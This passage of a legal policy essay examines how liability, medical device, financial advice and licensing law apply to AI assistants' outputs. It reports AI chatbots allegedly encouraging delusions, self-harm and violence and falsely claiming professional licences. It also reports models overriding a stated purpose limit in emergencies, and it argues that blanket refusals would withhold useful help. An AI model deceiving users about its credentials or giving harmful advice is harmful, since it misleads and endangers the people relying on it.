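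The two positions are hard to combine. Under *Anderson v. TikTok*, Section 230 does not protect a company's own expression, so a provider that claims its answers as its own speech weakens its claim to be a host. It can avoid the choice for a while by relying on listeners' rights. Goldman's point about words seems right, and in *Brown* the Supreme Court protected games whose players shape the story. But some claims can succeed even if the output is speech. For example, courts award damages for defamation under rules adapted to the First Amendment.

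#### Defects in the app and ideas within it

For the product claim, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". She put four complaints in the first category: the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component.

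Goldman rejects this line. He argues that app design is itself expression, and that no one can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He also argued that the First Amendment prevented the government from requiring age checks, so an app without them could not be defective. *Paxton* weakened that last argument considerably a month later, at least for sites with a large share of sexual material.

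The line between design and content works for some features. A jury can decide whether an app should have had a reporting button without reading any of its replies. The line works badly for training, because a provider that teaches its model to sound human, or to answer questions about doses, shapes the wording of the model's replies. If a lawyer for the woman in the running example called the advice about two pills a design defect, fixing it would mean changing the content of the assistant's answer.

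Older cases on printed instructions point in two directions. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to work as intended might be a product as well. The explicit story clearly resembles the book. The reply about the pills resembles the chart because the woman means to follow it that night, but the mushroom hunters also meant to follow their encyclopedia.

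Garcia's case will not resolve this question. The companies agreed to settle it in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal, so the ruling binds no other court. Plaintiffs can still use the ruling as a template by pleading missing safeguards and keeping the chatbot's actual words in the background.

EU legislation draws a similar line. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. European courts will therefore also have to decide whether an AI assistant's wrong dosage advice is a software defect or merely wrong information.

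### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are suing OpenAI on a claim that depends less on who authored the content. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

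OpenAI's own statements about safety are not information from "another" content provider, so Section 230 should not protect them, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. The Federal Trade Commission also alleged deception over the advertised rating of Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas. By alleging deception, the states also avoid having to prove that a chatbot is a product.

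Even in a claim about advertising, the states need evidence of what ChatGPT told people, and how often, to show that "safe" was false. A court would have to decide how many harmful replies are too many for a company that advertised safety but never promised perfection. OpenAI could also settle such a claim by changing its advertising, unless the states obtain an order that covers ChatGPT's behaviour.

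## Medical answers and the test of intended purpose

The states' complaints against OpenAI rely on what the company said about ChatGPT, and much of medical device law also depends on what a seller says a product is for. A small rubber hammer is a medical device when a company sells it for testing reflexes, but not when a hardware shop sells it for tapping tiles into place.

The argument for leaving general-purpose assistants outside device law rests on intended purpose. A product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and regulators infer that purpose mainly from the maker's claims. Providers of general-purpose assistants claim no medical purpose and often disclaim one. By this argument, an assistant is not a device, even if it answers many questions about blood pressure.

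This is mostly right as a description of European law. But American regulators can look well beyond a company's claims, and OpenAI's disclaimer became harder to accept as stated in January 2026, when the company launched a product dedicated to health.

### The American, European and British definitions

The American statute covers an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by Harvard students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, sets out this wording and argues that the FDA already has the authority to regulate these chatbots.

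The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) explicitly mentions software and lists more medical purposes, including monitoring, prediction and prognosis. It defines "intended purpose" as the use given in the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional or sales material and clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention what customers do with the product.

The regulation's preamble adds that software for general purposes is not a device "even when used in a healthcare setting", and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. That makes sense for a word processor in a hospital, which contains nothing medical until a doctor types it in. But the wording also seems to exempt an AI assistant that can discuss drug doses from the day it is released.

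British law also starts from the manufacturer's claims. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), says that a model is "unlikely to qualify" as a device if its developer directs it only toward general purposes and makes no medical claims. A model probably does qualify if someone develops, adapts or directs it toward medical purposes, or if its developer claims that it can be used for them. A company could therefore turn its assistant into a device by adding medical claims to its website.

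*Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) describes a health app that shows the claims test working as designed. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, which had an estimated five million downloads, offered a chatbot called "AI Doctor" that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users could choose among five personas, each presented as an expert in a different medical field. When a tester described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and did not mention a blood clot in the lung.

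The app opened with a warning that it was no substitute for professional advice. Freyer and colleagues still considered it a device because of the medical purpose it claimed. This seems clearly right, since a company cannot market an app as a doctor and then use a disclaimer to deny its medical purpose. But GPT-4 could have given the same answer inside ChatGPT, where nobody had called it a doctor. The claims test treats the two answers differently even if the wording is identical.

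According to its preamble, the European regulation should also cover some products whose makers claim only an aesthetic or other non-medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, if they work like medical devices and carry similar risks. Legislators can therefore extend the rules to products without a medical purpose, although here they did so by listing particular groups of products.

### What counts as evidence of intent in the United States

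Under American law, a product's intended use depends on the company's "objective intent", and the company's own account of its product is only one source of evidence. Under the FDA's rule, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the agency can also infer intent from a product's design or composition and from the circumstances of its distribution. Even a use that the company neither labels nor advertises can count, if the company knows about it. When the FDA revised the rule in 2021, it said its longstanding view allowed "any relevant source of evidence". Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a law firm's summary, lists internal company documents, consumer intent and a product's "well-known uses and abuses" among these sources.

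OpenAI publishes figures on the health questions people ask ChatGPT, so it could hardly deny knowing about this use. The FDA's rule limits how much such knowledge counts only when a company's device is already authorised or exempt from review and health care providers put it to a new use. The rule does not protect the provider of an assistant that the FDA has never reviewed and that patients use directly.

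Knowledge is still weak evidence by itself. The publisher of a home medical encyclopedia also knows that readers look up their own symptoms. The rule lets the FDA consider such facts but doesn't specify how much is enough, and the agency has had mixed results with this kind of argument. In 1996 it claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, relying on why people smoked and on company documents about nicotine, although the tobacco companies made no medical claims. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the claim because Congress had dealt with tobacco separately. The Court assumed, without deciding, that a product could meet the definition without any medical claim.

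Martin and Peile rely more on design. They argue that if ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health product, has nothing to stop people from seeking a diagnosis, the missing guardrail is a design feature and therefore evidence that OpenAI intends that use. This goes too far, because nearly every product lacks safeguards against some foreseeable use. A kitchen scale does not become a medical device because people can weigh their medicine on it. The features OpenAI built into its health product are better evidence of its intent than the absence of a guardrail.

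According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company has worked with more than 260 physicians, who gave feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times, and it tests the model behind ChatGPT Health against standards that physicians wrote. A regulator could use this to show that the company designed the model to give medical guidance. A provider that never consulted a doctor would leave much less evidence of medical intent, although its answers would probably be worse. If the FDA relied heavily on design, it would have to reassure companies that testing medical answers for safety does not count against them.

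### The exemption for clinical decision support

Congress took some medical software out of the device definition in 2016. The FDA explained how it reads the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it first published on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. Clinical decision support means software that helps someone make a medical decision. To be exempt, a software function has to meet four criteria:

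- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

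The table applies these to the running example, in which a woman asks whether to take two blood-pressure pills after missing one. It compares her question with the same question from her pharmacist.

| Criterion | The woman asks | Her pharmacist asks |
|---|---|---|
| No image or signal | Met | Met |
| Medical information | Probably met | Probably met |
| Recommendations to a professional | Not met | Met if the answer offers options |
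| Basis open to review | Not met, since no professional is involved | Met only if the provider explains its data, method and testing |

The woman's question does not qualify because she is not a health professional, however good the answer is. The pharmacist's question could qualify, but a general-purpose assistant would have difficulty meeting the last criterion. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's underlying data and validation studies, and it counts software as a device when professionals cannot see which facts led to a recommendation. The agency also treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, so an assistant that assesses a picture of a rash fails the first criterion even if a dermatologist sent the picture.

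A product that fails the exemption is not automatically a device, because the exemption only removes things that the definition would otherwise cover. A provider can still argue that its assistant never met the definition because the company did not intend it for medical use. The FDA's guidance makes that argument harder to make than one might expect. It says that software functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device", without any condition about the maker's claims. However, the guidance as a whole is about intended functions, and a provider would certainly argue that the condition is implied.

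One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from planned carbohydrates, blood glucose and expected exercise. If the woman had diabetes, she could type the same three facts into an assistant, which would do much the same arithmetic. The calculator's maker has to meet the device rules, but on the argument from intended purpose, the assistant's provider does not, because it never offered its product as an insulin calculator.

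The January guidance relaxed the third criterion for professionals but changed very little for patients. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single specific answer instead of a list of options. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the new guidance drops that language, and the agency now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the document is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

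FDA Commissioner Marty Makary sounded less strict than his agency's text. He told Fox Business that if something is "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google", the FDA is "not going to outrun that lion" (*FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). He added that the agency would not shut such a product down over one inaccurate result.

This is a statement about enforcement and does not settle what the law covers. The FDA has long chosen not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk device software, and its guidance keeps those policies in place for patients' software. But the agency can change its position, and a television interview would give a provider little protection if a later commissioner did so. Makary's phrase also presupposes an answer to the disputed question. An assistant provides information when it explains what a beta blocker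 is, but it gives the woman a recommendation when it tells her to skip the missed pill.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA issued its guidance. It is a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memory, where users can connect their medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI said it helps users understand test results, prepare for appointments and get advice on diet and exercise, but is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company first offered the feature to a small group of users and, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026), rolled it out in July.

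The general-purpose argument does not fit this product well, because OpenAI built, named and tested it for health. The company has to rely instead on the disclaimer or on the exclusion for wellness products.

The disclaimer mentions only diagnosis and treatment, while the American legal definition also includes mitigation and prevention, and the European one includes monitoring. In its announcement, OpenAI gives "How's my cholesterol trending?" as a sample question and promises to help users understand patterns over time. Answering that question for someone diagnosed with high cholesterol looks much like monitoring a condition. OpenAI at first kept ChatGPT Health out of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. It gave no reason in the announcement, and data protection law could explain the decision as easily as device law.

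The wellness exclusion is also uncertain. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* describes an FDA example of a smart watch that assesses sleep, heart rate and blood pressure. The watch counts as a low-risk wellness product unless its maker implies that people can use it in a medical or clinical context. A service that reads hospital records and explains laboratory results is closer to a clinical context than the watch, even if its maker also recommends workouts.

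OpenAI can reasonably reply that relatives and librarians explain already issued laboratory reports to patients in plain words every day. Much of what people ask for in ChatGPT Health is probably this kind of explanation. But nothing separates such a request from the next question in the conversation, which may be whether the result means cancer.

If the FDA decided that ChatGPT Health was a device, ordinary ChatGPT would still answer health questions. It suggests moving to Health when a user starts a health conversation, but the user can decline. Under the purpose test, Health, which has extra privacy protections and access to the patient's records, could need premarket review, while ordinary ChatGPT would not. A company that wanted to avoid review would therefore be better off not offering a health product.

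### Telling a model what its purpose is

A provider could try to make its disclaimer true by instructing the model to stay within it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether this works on the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They began each conversation by telling the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it could support a professional's judgment but not direct it, especially in urgent cases.

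The researchers wrote scenarios for five specialties and ran each one five times per model. The models first received a question about preventive care, and none of their final answers broke the rules. They then received an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. In the emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's answers and 13 of Llama-3's 25 (52%) gave the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment instruction that makes software a device.

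The study matters because it showed that a written statement of purpose, placed at the start of the model's input, did not control what the model produced once the situation became urgent. It was small and the models are now more than two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current assistants would behave. It also did not show that GPT-4 was legally a device, because that depends on OpenAI's intentions rather than on a sample of answers.

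The answers that broke the rules were mostly good. GPT-4 advised calling the emergency services in every scenario and suggested naloxone for the overdose, which is standard advice for a bystander. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems too generous to Llama-3, which recommended aspirin for a stroke in one of their own examples, since aspirin is dangerous if the cause is bleeding. Still, a model that followed its instructions perfectly would often have been less useful to the patient. The journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), concludes that regulation is needed if such models are formally deployed for clinical use, but leaves open what to do when people ask them for medical advice outside such deployments.

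### Products that outgrow their stated purpose

The MHRA held a workshop on this problem in February 2026 and published the findings in June as *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. The report records the views of people from industry, the health service and universities, and the MHRA states that it is not agency policy. The discussion began with the observation that traditional devices have fixed designs, so their purpose seldom changes unless the manufacturer changes it. A product built on a language model can gain new abilities with an update, or turn out to have abilities that nobody validated, while the purpose on its label stays the same.

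The delegates considered two real products. The first, TORTUS, listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes, and its maker has registered it in the lowest risk class. The delegates asked when note-taking becomes decision support, for example if the software begins to select which findings matter. They also worried that doctors who find the notes accurate will stop checking them, which would increase the product's influence on treatment without any change to the software.

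The other product was Nu, a health coach that the British company Numan currently offers as a wellness tool. Numan planned to add personalised explanations of blood tests. Delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary when it began to interpret an individual's medical data, or when Numan claimed that Nu could manage, diagnose or treat a condition. ChatGPT Health already explains users' test results, so on this view it would also be at the boundary if OpenAI offered the same features in Britain.

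The delegates felt that a product's status should depend on what it does and the risks it poses, and that a manufacturer's stated intent or a simple disclaimer is not enough. They were less consistent about wording, since they thought "You have this disease" probably made software a device but "You may have this disease" did not. Under that test, a provider could avoid device status by training its model to write "may" more often. In the MHRA's own account of the risk classes, by contrast, an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson.

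The workshop also raised the problem that keeping a product strictly within its validated purpose makes it less useful, and patients can then turn to a competing general-purpose assistant with no such limits. Delegates strongly recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. Companies in the regulated market would obviously benefit from that restriction. It would also be hard to justify, since many health questions are general and anyone can already look up the answers in a library.

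### Judging purpose by what a product does

The delegates' main proposal amounts to a functional reading of purpose. A regulator would look at what ordinary users get when they ask ordinary questions, and treat the product as intended for whatever it regularly does. A company could not avoid regulation of its therapy chatbot by calling it a friend. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) applies the idea to mental health, arguing that language models with therapy-like functions should be regulated as medical devices because of documented harms, including suicides.

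American regulators could partly do this under the existing rule by giving more weight to design and known use. The European Union would probably need new legislation, because its definition of intended purpose refers only to information the manufacturer supplies. The treatment of coloured contact lenses shows that legislators can take this step, but a list entry would be harder to write for a product with so many uses than for one kind of lens.

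One objection is that if regular medical use were enough to make a product a device, search engines and textbooks would be devices too. Millions of people type their symptoms into Google, and Google knows this. People buy medical textbooks to learn how to diagnose and treat diseases, so the FDA would have to review even a nursing manual. Makary's remark, which put ChatGPT and Google in the same category, suggests that he saw no clear difference between them.

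The objection defeats any version of the test based on use alone, but it is weaker against a test based on who applies the medical knowledge to the patient. A textbook gives the rule for missed doses and a traditional search engine finds the manufacturer's leaflet, but in both cases the reader works out what the information means for her. An assistant takes the drug, missed dose and time she typed in and returns a decision about what to do tonight. Martin and Peile draw a similar distinction between health chatbots and the website WebMD, because a chatbot tailors its answer to the user's own records. The FDA already recognises something close to this distinction, since it does not count software that solely displays or prints medical information as decision support.

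*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on AI and patient information, describes the same change, from sources "similar to health textbooks" to tools that may influence clinical decisions. The two kinds of product are no longer fully separate. Google now shows AI summaries above its links, and if the woman types her question there, the summary may tell her not to double the dose. Under the functional test, that answer would count but the links beneath it would not. The objection is therefore partly right about today's search engines, and we should accept that result rather than treat the summary as only a link.

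The test would cover a small part of what assistants write, if Anthropic's figure of 1.6% of Claude conversations is a guide. Some of those questions are harmless, such as how much water to drink, so the FDA would have to keep ignoring low-risk answers, as it does for other software. It would also need an alternative to disease-by-disease premarket review. The agency asked for comments on generative AI in medical devices in August 2026, as Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked it in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition.

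Providers could also avoid device status by refusing to answer personal medical questions. The woman would then be advised to call a pharmacist, which is less helpful at midnight than in the afternoon. In the emergencies that Weissman and colleagues tested, a strict refusal would have withheld correct advice about naloxone from someone standing next to an overdose victim. A functional rule would need an exception for ordinary first aid, which is difficult to make because urgency is a reason to regulate under the FDA's current criteria.

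## Financial and other professional advice as a regulated activity

Financial advice is regulated as an activity, just as pharmacists' advice is. When a pharmacist tells a customer to skip a missed pill, a licensing law applies to what the pharmacist does for the customer, whether they speak at the counter or by telephone. Under a rule of this kind, a regulator has to decide whether the provider of an AI assistant, by running it, is in the business of giving advice, and does not have to classify the assistant itself.

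Regulating advice as an activity seems to suit a general-purpose product, because the rule would apply to a pension answer but not to an explicit story. But a provider that needed a licence for its pension answers would have to meet the regulator's requirements as a company, even if those answers were a tiny share of its assistant's output.

### The American definition of an investment adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers any person or company that, for compensation, engages in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. It also covers those who regularly issue reports on securities for pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, published a broad reading of each element in 1987:

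- Compensation means any economic benefit. The adviser need not charge separately for the advice, and the money need not come from the client.
- Advising does not have to be the company's main business. It is enough to give advice about specific securities on more than rare and isolated occasions.
- Advice about securities includes advice on how much to hold in shares or funds as opposed to other assets.

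An adviser usually has to register with the SEC or a state and owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means putting their interests ahead of its own.

The Act excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose investment advice is "solely incidental" to their profession. The exclusion lists only those four professions, so it does not cover a software company, even if the company argues that investment answers are incidental to an AI product that mostly helps with emails and code.

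The more promising exclusion for a provider is the one for publishers of genuine newspapers, news magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC revoked the adviser registration of Christopher Lowe's firm after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters that told thousands of subscribers which stocks to buy and sell, and the SEC sued to stop him.

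All eight justices who took part ruled for Lowe. Justice Stevens wrote for five of them that Congress had been concerned with personal relationships of trust, where an adviser can abuse a client's confidence. Lowe's newsletters offered the same commentary to everyone who paid. The Court found them genuine because they did not tout stocks for hidden payment, and found their circulation regular enough because Lowe did not time the issues to market events. The exclusion applied only while his communication with subscribers stayed entirely impersonal. The newsletters also advertised a telephone hotline for current information. Under this reasoning, Lowe would have lost the exclusion if he had used the hotline to discuss a caller's own savings.

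An assistant is more like that hotline than the newsletter. Each reply goes to one person and answers that person's question, so "circulation" describes it poorly.

### The British line between guidance and a personal recommendation

British law starts from a wider definition. It is a regulated activity to advise an investor or potential investor, by way of business, on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Calling a fund a good buy is advice on its merits, whereas stating its charges is information.

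A personal recommendation is narrower, because it must recommend a particular transaction and either take the person's circumstances into account or present the transaction as suitable for that person. A chatbot reply that ends "so this fund is right for you" can therefore qualify even if the user has said almost nothing about herself.

Since 2018, firms that already hold a suitable authorisation have needed permission to advise only when they make personal recommendations. They can offer guidance, which explains products or narrows the options, without that permission. Companies with no authorisation still face a wider test. As the law is worded, a remark that counts as guidance from a bank could therefore be regulated advice from a general-purpose AI provider with no authorisation.

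Britain has its own exclusion for newspapers and for regularly updated news or information services. It applies if the principal purpose of the service, taken as a whole, is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people into transactions. A general-purpose assistant would easily meet that condition, since most of what it writes has nothing to do with investing. It would have more trouble showing that it is a regularly updated news or information service.

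A third category, "targeted support", now lies between guidance and full advice. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned from its executive director Sheldon Mills, explains that targeted support lets authorised firms make recommendations designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. For example, a pension company could suggest an option to all its customers near retirement who hold only cash, without examining each customer's finances.

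### The pension question under both tests

Suppose the woman in the running example asks whether to move her pension into a fund she names, and the assistant tells her to do it.

Under the US Investment Advisers Act, the compensation element is probably met, because the user may pay a subscription or see advertisements that earn the provider money. Shares in the fund are securities, so the subject-matter element is met too. The provider would argue that it is not in the business of giving advice, because it does not present itself as an adviser. But the SEC's reading also covers anyone who gives specific advice more than rarely, and a popular assistant probably does so every minute. The publisher exclusion does not apply if the answer responds to the user's situation.

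The British test gives a similar result. She is an investor, the fund is a particular investment, and "do it" is a view on the merits. The remaining element is whether the provider acts by way of business, which Mills explains as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. Providers run their assistants continuously and for profit, but they could reply that their business is answering questions in general. Neither the FCA nor a court has clearly said how the test applies to such a product.

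Her wording can change the result, as the table shows.

| What she types | What the assistant answers | Advisers Act | British law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What does this fund charge?" | The annual fee | No advice | Information |
| "Is this a good fund?" | "Yes, it is a strong choice for long-term savers" | Advice, but impersonal, so *Lowe* may help | Advice on the merits, but not a personal recommendation |
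| "I'm 61, I retire in three years and this is all I have. Should I move it into this fund?" | "No, it holds too many shares for you" | Personal advice | Personal recommendation |

The last request differs from the one above it by three facts about the user. The model and the provider's terms are the same in every row. These facts do not have to appear in the request. An assistant with memory may know from an earlier conversation that the user retires in three years and use that fact when she asks only whether the fund is good. A filter that checked only the latest message would miss this.

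In the survey for the Mills Review, 24% of those who used AI for financial services said they had uploaded personal data or documents about themselves. Users of the finance feature that OpenAI announced in May 2026 connect their accounts to it, so a recommendation about their investments there would almost always draw on their circumstances.

The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, while tools built to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). This looks more like the purpose test in medical device law than a test of activity. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett challenged the FCA's view in the trade press. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he wrote that the conclusion that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving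 regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny", though he accepted that there were real legal complications.

Fatchett's doubt seems justified for answers like the one in the last row. The British test does not mention what a tool was built for, and a bank clerk who gave the same answer could not defend it by saying that clerks mostly do other things. The "by way of business" element is the best legal support for the FCA's position. The FCA also has a practical reason for caution, because unauthorised advising is a crime, and declaring these answers to be regulated advice would mean accusing every large AI provider of committing it.

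### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Mills to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030, and the FCA published the review on 6 July 2026. Mills concluded that the activity-based perimeter remains broadly sound. The FCA can regulate an activity whoever carries it on. But the review found that general-purpose models may deliver "advice-like support", more personal than targeted support allows, while operating outside the perimeter.

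The evidence on consumers comes from an April 2026 survey of 5,026 people. In it, 26% agreed that general-purpose AI tools provide reliable financial "information or advice", and 36% disagreed. Among people who already use AI in financial services, 57% agreed. According to the review's summary, about 26% trust these tools to advise them on money, but that figure could include people who trust a chatbot only to explain what an annuity is.

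Only 40% of respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress if something went wrong after they took financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. The rest either wrongly believed that some protection existed or did not know. A customer of an authorised adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay.

Pension decisions are among those people are more likely to use AI for. Of those who had shopped for, taken out or switched a pension or retirement savings product in the past year, 29% had used AI to help, compared with 8% for home insurance. The pension figure is based on only about 250 respondents (5% of the sample), of whom roughly 70 had used AI. The highest figure, 45% for debt advice, is based on even fewer respondents, about 100.

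Mills recommended that the FCA review the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose models outside the perimeter, and finish within three to six months. The legal part would cover how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation, and how the business test applies to a general-purpose tool. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or keep the current approach. The FCA cannot change the perimeter itself because HM Treasury, the finance ministry, sets it.

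### Whether the perimeter review has reported

The six months end on 6 January 2027, and the FCA does not appear to have published the review by early December 2026. *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the FCA was still considering in September whether to hold one. On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in a speech that the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into existing work. EconoTimes reported this but did not say which one the FCA had left out.

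Three days after the speech, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). If that holds, the second of Mills's outcomes is ruled out for now, leaving new guidance or no change. In November the FCA issued *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services.

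The FCA has so far asked for warnings on chatbots. Rusu called on AI providers to use "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). Disclaimers would help correct the misunderstanding that the survey found, since a user who knows that she has no protection may check the answer elsewhere. They would not give her any protection. Nor would they change the legal position, because a disclaimer does not change what the assistant recommended.

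### The arguments over extending it

The main argument for extending the perimeter is that companies doing the same thing should follow the same rules. An authorised adviser who tells the woman to leave her pension alone has to check that the recommendation suits her, keep records and answer to the ombudsman. An AI provider whose assistant gives the same answer has none of these duties. Most regulated firms that responded to the Mills Review raised concerns about competing under unequal rules, and some reported that regulation keeps them from offering personal support that unregulated AI services already provide. International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* quotes PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, making the same argument.

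These firms have a commercial interest, but their complaint is accurate. A bank that follows the targeted support rules has to address a customer as one of a group, so its chatbot may have to be vaguer than ChatGPT about that customer's pension. Mills was also concerned about financial incentives. AI companies may come to earn referral fees or sell placement in their answers, and a user could mistake a paid recommendation for a neutral one. The FCA's rules already require authorised firms to deal with such conflicts.

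One argument against extending regulation to chatbots is that only about 9% of British consumers receive regulated financial advice in a year. For most of the others, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a web search, a relative or no help. The Mills Review cites an FCA estimate that about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, which suggests that doing nothing also costs consumers money. If providers needed full authorisation to answer the pension question, many would probably train their models to refuse it, and people who cannot pay an adviser would lose most.

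Cheap help is worth protecting only if it is good. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance company, told International Adviser that the advice gap "will not be closed by giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot". Debt advisers told the Mills Review about clients who had first received incorrect information from general-purpose AI and had to be steered back to a safer course. These accounts show that the harm exists but not how common it is. The case for extension depends heavily on whether people who follow an assistant's pension answers end up better or worse off than similar people who get no help, which surveys about trust cannot measure.

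The Treasury can already use the Designated Activities Regime to subject a particular activity to FCA rules without requiring the company to become an authorised firm. A narrow rule of this kind could require an assistant to disclose any payment connected with a recommendation and to ask about age, debts and other savings before recommending a pension fund. Mills also suggested relaxing the rules for authorised firms so that they could eventually use AI on a more individual basis, and proposed a public-interest AI service to build people's financial capability. Relaxing the rules would reduce the unfairness to firms but would not help someone who loses money after following ChatGPT's recommendations.

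### AI therapy and the licensed professions

Doctors, lawyers and therapists also work under activity rules. A state typically defines the practice of the profession, bars anyone without a licence from practising it, and reserves titles such as "psychologist" for licence holders. American states have begun to apply all three to AI, most actively in mental health.

Illinois regulates therapy as an activity. Since August 2025, its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has barred people and companies from providing or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration and some record-keeping, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

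Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 2025, prohibits providers from representing that their AI can provide professional mental health care. It also prohibits them from offering a system specifically programmed to do something that would count as such care if a human did it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000.

Nevada's and Illinois's laws could treat the same conversation with a general-purpose assistant differently. Suppose a widower tells the assistant that he has not slept since his wife died, asks how to get through the night, and talks with it about his grief for an hour. The provider is probably safe under Nevada's law, because it neither advertised therapy nor programmed the assistant specifically for it. Illinois defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, which could include this conversation. The provider would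 probably answer that the replies are self-help material, which the Illinois law exempts if the material does not claim to be therapy. That exemption fits a book about grief better than a conversation in which each reply depends on what the widower has just said.

Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has prohibited developers and deployers of AI from using terms or phrases, in advertising or in the product's output, that imply a licensed human is providing health care. The boards that license health professionals enforce it. If an assistant tells a user "as your nurse, I'd skip the missed pill", the words "as your nurse" violate the law. AB 489 does not cover the same advice without those words, however bad the advice is.

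Enforcement since 2025 has mostly followed the California pattern, in that regulators have pursued false claims of professional status more readily than bad advice:

- In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission completed a settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The company paid $193,000. The commission alleged that it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.
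- In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly presented themselves as mental health professionals and invented qualifications.
- In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker, alleging that one of its characters had claimed to be a psychiatrist with a licence in the state.

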